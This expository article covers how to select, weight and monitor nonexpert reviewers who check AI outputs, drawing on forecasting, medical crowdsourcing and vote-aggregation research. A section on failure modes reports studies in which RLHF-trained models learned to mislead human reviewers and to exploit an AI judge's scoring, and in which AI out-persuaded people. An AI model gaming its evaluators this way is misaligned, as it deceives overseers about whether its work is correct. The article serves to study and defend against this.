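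Each year the Good Judgment Project put the most accurate 2% of its forecasters together in teams for the next year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, across hundreds of questions on many topics. It should have fallen back towards the average if luck had produced their scores. Selection doesn't fully explain their accuracy, because they also gained from working in teams with other strong forecasters. The project also had much more evidence to select on than a 20-item test provides, since a season usually had more than 100 questions.

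Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, separated skill from teamwork by analysing 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone. They randomly split each person's questions in half and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on the two halves. People's ranks correlated less from one season to the next, at 0.37 and 0.44 in two comparisons. People's effort and circumstances probably change over a year, which is another reason to keep measuring after hiring.

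*Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) analysed 547 Mechanical Turk workers from another forecasting tournament, the nearest match to a paid online crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation between these workers' accuracy on two sets of questions as 0.54. A worker who did very well on one set would therefore be about half as far above average on the other. Selecting by score is still worthwhile, but an organiser who takes scores at face value will overestimate how well the chosen reviewers will perform.

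### Following the best record in Supreme Court predictions

A contest to predict US Supreme Court rulings is closer to legal work, and it shows how much a minimum amount of evidence matters. In *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017), Katz, Bommarito and Blackman analysed predictions by 7,284 people on 425 cases between 2011 and 2017. Anyone could enter for free, and the contest didn't separate lawyers from other people, so the results are not specifically about nonexperts. For each case, the researchers used only information available before the ruling.

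| Way of predicting | Cases predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always predict that the Court will reverse the lower court | 64.6% |
| Follow the majority of participants | 66.4% |
| Follow whoever has the best record so far | 65.7% |
| Follow whoever has the best record among people with at least five past cases | 72.8% |
| Best of 277,201 ways of choosing and weighting participants | 80.8% |

Following whoever had the best record, with no minimum number of past cases, was barely more accurate than always predicting a reversal. Someone who had predicted only one case, correctly, had a perfect record, so the top predictor was often just lucky. Requiring at least five past cases raised accuracy by about seven points.

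The 80.8% figure overstates what an organiser could expect, for the same reason that the best of 1,000 test scores does. Katz and colleagues chose the method after trying 277,201 on the same cases, and the best one probably fitted some quirks of those cases by chance. On average, their methods were about 74% correct, 9.5 points better than always predicting a reversal. The average is a fairer estimate for an organiser that picks a reasonable rule in advance. The researchers suggest starting with about ten people who have each predicted at least ten cases, a range in which small changes to the rule made little difference to the results.

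High turnover would make such a rule hard to use. Only 108 of the 7,284 participants took part in three or more of the six yearly terms, and six took part in all of them. When a reviewer leaves, the organiser loses what it spent building that reviewer's track record, so paying good reviewers enough to stay may be cheaper than continually testing new ones.

### What reasoning tests and qualifications predict

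A general test would be cheaper than items a specialist has to write, and the organiser could use it for every job. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared how well several kinds of information predicted the accuracy of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters on questions not used in the measurement.

| What an organiser might know about a person | Strength of correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on other questions | 0.74 |
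| How close the person's forecasts are to the group's | 0.60 |
| Score on reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Score on a test of political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | 0.01 |
| Person's rating of their own expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was by far the best predictor of how accurate a forecaster would be, while an advanced degree and confidence in one's own expertise were useless. The project mostly attracted educated people, so education might still matter in a more mixed crowd. Forecasters with more experience, measured by the number of questions they attempted, tended to be somewhat less accurate.

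Scoring people by how close their forecasts were to the group's worked well, and an organiser can do this before knowing any answers. But like peer prediction, it fails when reviewers make the same mistake.

Reasoning tests did much better in newer research. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 1,194 people tests of reasoning and skill with numbers, and found that scores correlated 0.67 with later forecasting accuracy. In an earlier group of 170 people, a 17-minute selection of the tests correlated 0.61 with accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the full 103-minute set. Participants forecast changes in numbers such as economic figures, so the tests and the forecasting probably drew on similar abilities. The participants may also have varied more in ability than the Good Judgment Project's forecasters, which makes a high correlation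 easier to find.

Most of the tests gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so they are better for screening people out than for choosing among the best. Merkle and colleagues also designed an adaptive version, in which software chooses each test based on the person's earlier results to avoid tests that are mostly uninformative because they are too hard or too easy for that person. The software picked the tests in much the same order for everyone, so a fixed order that starts with short, informative tests would work nearly as well. An organiser can also make a set of known-answer items more informative by dropping those that almost everyone gets right.

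The evidence is weaker for legal and medical questions. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants' accuracy correlated at 0.25 with their scores on a number-skills test and at 0.15 with their scores on a logical deduction test. Scores on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers did not predict accuracy. But each participant answered only four questions, so luck strongly affected their accuracy and would have hidden much of any real relationship. A short reasoning test is a reasonable first filter where specialists' time is very scarce, but these results don't justify using it in place of test items drawn from the job.

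### Carrying a record into another field

An organiser with good contract reviewers may want them to check medical summaries too. The forecasting research gives some reason to expect their skill to carry over, since the best forecasters did well on many topics. Atanasov and Himmelstein also report that, in Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, those who did better in their own speciality tended to do better outside it. The correlation was only 0.31 for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and 0.39 for calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match how often things happen.

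If reviewing worked the same way and scores varied equally in both fields, a reviewer 10 points above average on contracts would be about 3 points above average on medical summaries. That might justify inviting contract reviewers to take the medical test before inviting strangers, but they would still have to take it. The figure could well be lower, because Tetlock's experts were still judging political and economic events when they worked outside their speciality, whereas a discharge summary has little in common with a lease. It could also be higher for reviewers who succeed mainly by reading carefully, because that helps with both tasks.

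None of these studies measured whether people who are good at checking AI answers in one field are also good at it in another. An organiser can find out by giving reviewers with established records in one field 50 or more items with known answers from another. If the two sets of scores are clearly correlated, the organiser can shorten the entrance test for people with a good record elsewhere. If not, the organiser should recruit separately for each field and keep separate track records for reviewers who work in more than one.

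## Combining several reviewers' judgments

Even a reviewer with a good track record makes mistakes, so organisers usually have several people judge each output and combine their verdicts, a step researchers call aggregation. In the experiments so far, a simple vote has done nearly as well as more elaborate methods. Extra reviewers add little if they make the same mistakes as the rest of the group.

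### Counting votes

The simplest rule is to follow the majority. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84% and a majority of nine 90%. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as such a group grows, provided each reviewer is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, adding reviewers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

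Reviewers can be right on most outputs and still miss most of the errors, in which case a majority vote misses even more. For example, if nine reviewers each flag 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will flag only about 27% of the wrong outputs.

| Flags needed, out of nine | Group's catch rate | Group's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 61% |
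| 2 | 93% | 23% |
| 3 | 77% | 5% |
| 5 (a majority) | 27% | 0.1% |

A majority vote would catch fewer errors than one reviewer. Requiring only three reviewers to flag an output would catch nearly twice as many errors as one reviewer, with about half the false alarms. Real groups will do worse than these figures suggest because reviewers make some of the same mistakes, but the organiser should still choose how many flags to require by testing several thresholds on items with known answers.

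Some outputs need fewer votes than others. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time, and the organiser stops collecting votes on an output once one verdict leads by two. The result will be right 94% of the time after about three votes on average, while a fixed panel needs five votes to do as well. Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, tested a more refined version that starts with two people and adds others only while the estimated confidence in the answer is too low. It needed up to 50% fewer judgments than a non-adaptive method, with similar accuracy. However, if the first two people miss the same error, they will agree and the organiser will stop asking.

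### Giving better reviewers more weight

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. If one person is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time. Voting can help when reviewers are similarly accurate, as three people who are each right 75% of the time reach 84% together. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy* reports the same pattern for spine images, with groups beating their best member when the members were similarly accurate and doing worse when they differed too much.

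An organiser can deal with this by counting only the top scorers' votes, or by keeping everyone and giving better reviewers more weight. For questions with two options, the weight for a reviewer with accuracy *p* is

weight = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

If each reviewer's weight is the natural logarithm of their odds of being right, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. The 90% reviewer therefore outweighs five 60% reviewers, whose weights total 2.03, but not six. Someone who guesses has a weight of zero. If the organiser used accuracy itself as the weight, the five would outweigh the 90% reviewer by 3.0 to 0.9.

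The weights use logarithms because adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds. The odds that the 90% reviewer is right are 9 to 1, and the odds for each of the other five are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the five 1.5s together gives 7.6, which is less than 9, so the 90% reviewer's answer is chosen even when the other five all disagree, though it has only a 54% chance of being right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that these weights are the best possible if reviewers' mistakes are independent and the organiser knows how accurate each reviewer is.

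A reviewer's flag and a reviewer's acceptance should usually get different weights. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. A flag is then three times as likely on a wrong output as on a correct one, so it triples the odds of an error, while an acceptance halves them. If the model is right 90% of the time, the odds of an error start at 1 to 9. One flag raises the probability of an error to 25%, two independent flags raise it to 50%, and three independent flags raise it to 75%. If the model is right 99% of the time, three independent flags raise the probability to only 21%, but that is still a good reason for a specialist to look.

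Organisers never know reviewers' accuracy exactly. On raw scores, a reviewer who got 20 out of 20 would have infinite weight and overrule everyone else. Bary and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21 out of 22 and gives a weight of 3.0. The correction for luck in the previous section can reduce the weight much further. In a group that averages 75% with a skill spread of 5 points, a reviewer with a perfect score on 20 items has an estimated true accuracy of only about 80%, which gives a weight of 1.4.

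Reviewers can also state how likely they think an error is, and the organiser can combine these probabilities instead of votes. People's stated probabilities are often too extreme or too cautious, but known-answer items can correct them. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving crowdsourcing for AI through cognitive-inspired data engineering*, fit this formula separately for each person:

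log-odds of corrected probability = *a* × log-odds of stated probability + *b*.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0, the person is overconfident, and a stated 80% becomes 67%. The value of *b* corrects a general leaning towards one answer. Epping and colleagues cite forecasting research in which such corrections improved groups' combined forecasts. An organiser who just gives more weight to confident people, as in the post-debate votes described earlier, relies on their confidence without checking it.

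### Estimating error patterns without an answer key

Reviewers' verdicts contain some information about their accuracy even when nobody knows the right answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to use it to estimate the true answers and each person's error rates together. They had patient records in mind, which contain errors that nobody can check against the truth.

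1. Start with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdict on each output.
2. Treat these guesses as true and estimate how often each reviewer flags wrong outputs and correct ones. If there are more than two categories, estimate how often the reviewer confuses each category with each of the others.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how likely each output is to be wrong.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

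The method can account for a reviewer's habits as well as their overall accuracy. If a reviewer flags half of all items, their flags will count for little, but their acceptances may still be informative. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when the people or models labelling the same items have different systematic biases. It also describes GLAD, an extension that estimates each item's difficulty, so that a mistake on a hard item counts less against a reviewer than a mistake on an easy one.

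How often reviewers agree can reveal how accurate each one is. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla make unrelated mistakes, and each is equally accurate on right and wrong outputs. Anna and Ben agree on 74% of outputs, Anna and Carla on 66%, and Ben and Carla on 62%. If all three are better than chance, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for Anna, 80% for Ben and 70% for Carla. Without Carla, the organiser couldn't tell whether Anna and Ben were right 90% and 80% of the time, or 100% and 74%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three informative reviewers are enough even when each person's error rate can differ between right and wrong outputs.

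Now suppose Ben and Carla are as accurate as before but share a shortcut, such as accepting anything fluent, so they agree on 80% of outputs. The same calculation gives estimated accuracies of 97% for Ben, 82% for Carla and 75% for Anna. Anna, the most accurate reviewer, now gets the lowest estimate because the method, like peer prediction, rewards people who make the same mistakes.

Known-answer items give some protection. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test set for AI models that process video and sound, combined crowd labels with the Dawid-Skene method, but fixed the answers to a trusted set of items in advance and used those items to make the first estimate of each person's errors. An organiser with a steady supply of known-answer items can do the same and has little reason to rely on agreement alone.

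### When reviewers make the same mistakes

Groups improve on individuals because the others usually outvote one person's mistake, but they can't do so if most of them make the same mistake. The organiser can measure how much reviewers' errors overlap by scoring each reviewer on known-answer items, with 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and calculating the correlation between each pair of reviewers' scores. Two reviewers who are each wrong 20% of the time will both be wrong on 4% of items if their errors are independent, and on 7.2% if the correlation is 0.2.

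If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their combined vote varies as much as the vote of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

effective number of reviewers = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation *r* between reviewers' errors is 0.2, 24 reviewers are equivalent to 24/(1 + 23 × 0.2), or about four, independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers can never raise the equivalent number above 1/*r*, which is five in this case.

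| Reviewers | Correlation of 0.1 | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 7.3 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

This formula describes how much the vote varies, not how accurate the group is. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large enough group will still find the right answer if shared influences never make its members more likely to be wrong than right. But adding reviewers doesn't help with cases that mislead most of them. Suppose each reviewer is right 85% of the time on nine outputs in ten. The tenth omits a rule that few reviewers know, and they judge it correctly only 30% of the time. One reviewer would be right on about 80% of all outputs, and a majority vote of nine on about 90%. A majority vote of a thousand would also be right on about 90%, because it would get nearly all the ordinary outputs right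 and nearly all the omissions wrong.

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten AI judges comparing pairs of answers, but they were equivalent to only 3.5 independent judges.

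Better weighting couldn't make up for this. On the same sentences, Kohli got 72.2% by weighting judges by their measured accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method got 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain vote.

People may share fewer errors than AI models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent reviewers on similar tasks, which implies correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between their errors. However, the right answer in these data was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people shared counted as correct. These figures therefore probably overstate how independent human panels are.

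An organiser can avoid making shared mistakes more likely by collecting verdicts before reviewers talk to one another and by recruiting people with different backgrounds. Showing everyone the model's answer is likely to be especially harmful, because it pulls all the reviewers towards the same mistake.

### A crowd that diagnosed skin lesions

The best test of these methods on nonexperts comes from a contest on DiagnosUs, the kind of commercial labelling app that Kentley and colleagues used for moles. Duhaime, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Nonexpert crowds outperform expert individuals in diagnostic accuracy*, collected 144,383 opinions over two weeks. Users sorted images of skin lesions into seven types, including melanoma and ordinary moles, and had 20 seconds for each. Three-quarters of the images were for training, and users saw the right answer after each one. The rest came from a test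 set of 1,511 images, and users got no feedback on them. Daily prizes of up to $40 depended on how users did on the training images, but users didn't know in advance which images those were.

Duhaime and colleagues reached an accuracy of 78.1% by choosing the most popular answer. In an earlier study, dermatologists with at least ten years' experience averaged 74.7% on images from the same collection. A later analysis of the contest compared many ways of combining the votes, using people's scores on the training images to select or weight their votes.

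| Method | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| One vote per image | 56.9% |
| Eight votes, counted equally | 74.9% |
| All votes (usually 24), counted equally | 78.2% |
| Vote of the best scorer who saw the image | 78.0% |
| Votes of the seven best scorers | 80.3% |
| All votes, weighted by accuracy | 79.6% |
| All votes, weighted by each person's error pattern | 79.0% |
| Four best scorers, weighted by error pattern | 80.5% |
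| Individual dermatologists, on average | 74.7% |

The first eight votes raised accuracy by 18 points, and the next sixteen or so by only three. Shared mistakes may explain some of this smaller gain, but some images may also not show enough for a diagnosis, since doctors had often needed a biopsy to make one. The users had judged different images, so the later analysis didn't estimate how strongly their errors correlated.

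Selection and weighting together added at most 2.3 points to a plain vote. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because 80.5% was the best result among many combinations tried on the same test images. Weighting by accuracy gave the same result with or without logarithms. An organiser with 24 votes per output therefore gains little from a complicated method. One with only a few votes has more reason to choose reviewers carefully, since the best scorer alone did about as well as the whole crowd.

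However, the best scorer did much worse than the crowd on rare types of lesion. Ordinary moles made up 60% of the test images, so someone could have scored 60% by calling everything a mole. When each of the seven types counted equally, the plain vote still scored 78.2%, but the best scorer alone fell to 69.0%. Relying on the top two people also did worse than counting everyone. The best result on this measure was 79.6%, from counting the top eleven equally. People may overlook lesions they seldom see, as the prevalence effect predicts, and a lone reviewer has nobody to correct this. Errors may also be rare in AI outputs, which is a good reason not to rely on a single top scorer to check them.

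Accounting for how common each type was had a similar drawback. It raised overall accuracy by favouring common types when the vote was close, but lowered average accuracy across the seven types. An organiser whose model is nearly always right would face a similar trade-off, because a rule that maximises accuracy will dismiss many flags, including some on real errors.

The more detailed methods also needed much more data. With one to five scored answers per person, weighting by accuracy did worse than a plain vote. It matched the plain vote at about 20 and did better beyond that. Weighting by each person's own error pattern needed about 500 scored answers, because the organiser has to estimate how often that person confuses each type with each of the others. With two possible verdicts there are fewer rates to estimate, so fewer scored answers would probably be enough.

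The 315 participants had more medical experience than the general public. Of these, 56.5% were medical students, about 9% were preparing for medical school, and only about 10% had no medical experience, though most had no experience of dermatology. Sixty people gave 77% of the answers, and the more active participants tended to be more accurate. This is why a single vote was right 57% of the time although the average participant scored only 43% on the test images. The contest supports hiring partly trained people who keep practising, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary crowdworkers.

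The comparison with dermatologists needs the same care, because it compares a crowd with doctors who each worked alone from an image, without seeing the patient in person. Several dermatologists voting together would probably also have done better than one.

### What other medical images confirm

Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, used the same app to label short lung ultrasound videos. Users decided whether each clip showed no B-lines (bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. The researchers counted a vote only if the user had been right on at least 80% of their last 50 scored clips. Of 426 users, 114 cast votes that counted, and 53% of those 114 had medical experience.

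On 198 test clips, the crowd matched the majority view of six specialists 87.9% of the time, and the specialists matched it 85.0% of the time on average, a difference that could be due to chance. But each specialist's own view counted toward that majority. When the researchers compared each one with the majority of the other five, the specialists averaged 80.8% and the crowd 87.4%, a clear difference. Seven votes from users who passed the filter came close to the best result, similar to the quick early gains in the skin contest.

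The crowd did worse on one kind of clip than its overall score suggested. It was right on 99% of the clips with no B-lines, which made up 70% of the total. On clips with separate lines, it was right only half the time, compared with 64% for the specialists. The gap with the specialists could be chance, because there were only 36 such clips, but these clips accounted for three-quarters of the crowd's mistakes. A crowd can be good at confirming that nothing is wrong but poor at noticing a subtle problem, which is the harder part of checking AI outputs.

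The scoring may have made this worse. Once top users agreed on a clip that specialists hadn't labelled, the app treated their verdict as correct and scored other users against it. This gave users plenty of feedback at little cost, but it could also have taught them one another's mistakes. An organiser who extends an answer key this way should have a specialist check a sample of the new answers. The company behind the app sells crowd labels, and its staff took part in the research, so independent replications would be valuable.

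*Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (Rinner, Kittler and colleagues, 2020) partly repeats this finding with data from a different website. Its "nonexperts" were right 58.6% of the time alone, 64.9% in simulated groups of four and 68.5% in groups of eight. About eight less experienced people together again matched one expert, as individual experts averaged 68.4%. But the study defined an expert as someone with more than ten years' experience of using a dermatoscope. Among everyone who registered, 44% were qualified dermatologists, 26% were training to be dermatologists and 17% were general practitioners. The study therefore shows that doctors can gain from a second opinion, but it provides almost no evidence about people without credentials.

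Two of its details are still useful for choosing a voting rule. When asked only whether a lesion was malignant, groups of eight caught 77% of malignant lesions and single experts caught 74%. But the groups also raised false alarms on 20% of harmless lesions, compared with 14% for the experts. Groups and experts can therefore have similar overall accuracy but differ in how often they miss malignant lesions and how often they raise false alarms.

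Answers that took a person longer than usual were right 52% of the time, and quicker ones 61%. Combining eight slow answers gave the right result only 59% of the time, about as often as one ordinary answer, probably because people hesitate over the same hard images. Yet discarding slow answers didn't help groups of eight, which scored 68.4% with quick answers only. It therefore seems more useful to treat slow answers as a sign that a case is difficult than to discard them.

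### From images to written answers

Crowds can also judge text well by voting. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, asks volunteers to read the title and abstract of a research paper and decide whether it reports a randomised trial. In *Working with a new kind of team*, Noel‐Storr (2019) explains that the system accepts a verdict after four people in a row agree. Any disagreement or "unsure" sends the paper to a more experienced screener. In a test on 6,041 papers, the crowd found 99.1% of the trials and correctly rejected 99.0% of the other papers. About 15% of papers needed the more experienced screener.

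The same crowd did less well on harder questions. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, volunteers looked for studies that fitted a more complicated description, after only five practice papers. They found 109 of 123 (89%) and correctly rejected 96% of the irrelevant ones. In *Crowdsourcing the identification of studies for COVID‐19‐related Cochrane Rapid Reviews*, they found 94% to 100% of the relevant studies in four reviews but rejected only 71% to 89% of the irrelevant ones. Many of Cochrane's volunteers work or study in health. Noel‐Storr warns that this kind of voting needs questions with a right and a wrong answer. The volunteers, like the crowds who read privacy policies, were looking for a stated fact in a short text.

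Voting could be less effective for judging long AI answers. Each image in the skin contest belonged to one of seven types, so two people who chose "melanoma" meant the same thing. Two people who flag a contract summary may have found different problems, one of which may not be a problem at all, yet counting flags treats them as agreeing. Researchers who combine written diagnoses have faced the same difficulty. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, they had to translate each diagnosis into a standard medical term before they could add up the support for it, giving a person's first choice more weight than the second.

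Pooling diagnoses can work well when the people know the field. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, found that two people's combined lists of diagnoses were more accurate than one person's, and that groups of nonspecialists were more accurate than individual specialists. But their participants were doctors and medical students. An organiser can make nonexperts' flags easier to compare by asking each reviewer to mark the faulty sentence, then counting the votes on each sentence separately.

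Scored practice also takes much longer with text. Users of the skin app averaged 8.5 seconds per image, so they could complete 20 scored images in about three minutes and 500 in a little over an hour. A reviewer who needs 20 minutes for a legal answer, as in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, would need nearly seven hours for 20 scored answers and more than 160 hours for 500. For such work, most organisers could collect enough scored answers to weight reviewers by accuracy, but not enough to estimate each reviewer's detailed error patterns.

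Most research on medical images also asks people to produce an answer rather than check one. *A Survey of Crowdsourcing in Medical Image Analysis* (Ørting, Doyle and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 57 studies. Of the tasks in which crowds rated whole images, only 14% involved checking existing labels. People who label an image from scratch can make quite different mistakes from one another, but a persuasive answer may mislead everyone who reads it.

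An organiser can test whether combining votes helps before paying for a large group. It can have about ten reviewers judge the same items with known answers, then combine the votes of random groups of three, five and seven of them. It should compare the groups' catch rates at the same false-alarm rate, separately for false statements and omissions. If larger groups catch more false statements but no more omissions, the organiser can stop adding reviewers and spend the money on a specialist who can recognise what is missing.

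## How a working crowd fails, and how to notice

A crowd that checks AI outputs well in its first month may not do so a year later. The model may have changed in ways that make its errors harder to spot. Reviewers may have started using a chatbot, learned to recognise the known-answer test items, grown tired or left. Some of these problems leave reviewers' scores on the test items unchanged or even raise them, so an organiser has to track other measures too.

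### Models that learn to win approval

Many developers train models on people's ratings of their outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes errors harder for people to catch.

Their reviewers were 35 freelancers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students) and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The researchers first checked everyone's accuracy on practice examples. The freelancers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. The ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Reviewers earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether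 an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

Training barely made the models more accurate, but the share of their outputs that reviewers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The table's acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, while the last column covers all outputs that reviewers judged.

| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after | Reviewers whose overall error rate rose |
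|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted approval of careful judges | 41% | 65% | 71% |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 47% | 70% | 76% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% | 90% |

Reviewers tried at least as hard with the trained model. The freelancers used their full three minutes in both cases, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model made fewer of the errors that people usually look for, and some of its wrong programs passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

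These were small models, now several generations old, and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures won't carry over to current systems. Newer research with AI judges supports the same conclusion. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, which undermines training a model on its own verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained models on mathematics problems with a language model as judge. The models learned to exploit the judge, so the scores it gave them kept rising. Training two models to debate each other reduced this exploitation.

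An old track record can make such a change look like progress. Suppose a model is right half the time, and reviewers flag 70% of its wrong outputs and 20% of its correct ones. They will approve 55% of all outputs, and an organiser who knows both rates can calculate the model's true accuracy, 50%. Now suppose training leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but lowers the reviewers' catch rate to 52%, as it did for Wen's programmers. Reviewers will approve 64% of outputs, and an organiser still using the 70% catch rate will estimate the model's accuracy at 68%.

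The reviewers' scores on the old known-answer items won't reveal the mistake, because those items contain the old model's errors. The organiser should treat a rise in approvals as a reason to check. After each new version of the model, the organiser should have specialists examine a random sample of approved outputs, build new items from the errors they find and score every reviewer again. The reviewers' ranking may change as well as their average score, since 10% to 29% of Wen's reviewers did no worse on the trained model. An organisation that trains its own model should also keep all verdicts from some reviewers out of the training data.

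### Persuasive models and varied panels

A reviewer who can talk to the model faces a further risk, because its replies can persuade them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something else, randomly chosen crowdworkers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 crowdworkers by 7.2, elite competitive debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13.

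The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The AI's lead fell to about four points after they had further coaching and practised against the AI that had beaten them. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

These were political opinions, not verdicts with a right answer, and a persuasive model helps reviewers when it is correct. But the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue, and nonexpert reviewers usually know less than the model. An organiser can check for this effect by recording each reviewer's verdict before and after the conversation. If reviewers often abandon correct verdicts on items with known answers, the organiser should shorten the model's messages or replace the conversation with a fixed answer.

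A varied panel of reviewers may be harder for a model to exploit than a single judge, according to a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A model that has learned one judge's weakness can use it every time, but other members of a panel may not share that weakness.

The protection disappears if most of the panel does share it. In the table's first row, Wen's reviewers accepted 41% of the wrong reading answers before training and 65% after. If five such reviewers made independent mistakes and every answer were equally misleading, a majority would accept 33% before training and 76% after, so after training the vote would do worse than a single reviewer. Referring any answer that at least two of the five flag would lower the 76% to 43%, but would also cause more false alarms.

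The direct evidence for variety is preliminary and comes from AI judges. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss a debate before giving their verdicts. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of different models. In panels of copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, but that drop could be chance. Judges in the minority on these uniform panels gave up right answers 17% of the time and wrong ones 9% of the time. On the mixed panels, they gave up right answers 11% of the time and wrong ones 28% of the time. The judges on mixed panels also had different invented backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. The debaters weren't trained to exploit judges, so the experiment doesn't show how a panel would cope with a model that was.

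A varied group of reviewers can still make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that panels drawn from several families of AI models were less accurate than they would have been if their judges' errors were independent, at least when all the judges had the same instructions. Human reviewers who learn from the same tutorial could have this problem too. Organisers should test reviewers on items with known answers to see whether their errors differ.

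### Reviewers who ask a chatbot

A reviewer can paste an output into a chatbot and report the chatbot's verdict. The best evidence on how often paid online workers do this is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 people to 712,930 submissions they had made on Prolific, the research panel that supplied reviewers for many of the experiments described earlier. All 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% had used it on a study at least once, it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, with no clear increase over more than three years. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

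The true figure could be higher, because most of these people also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, because the study covered only regular ChatGPT users. For reviewing, the rate is probably higher than 1%. Most of the submissions were ordinary research studies, but assistance was more common on longer tasks, and checking a legal answer would be a longer task.

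The choice of platform matters because chatbot use can vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025, accepting only people with approval ratings above 98%. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants for probable chatbot use. Each group had only about 50 people, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Requiring a high approval rating doesn't screen out chatbot users.

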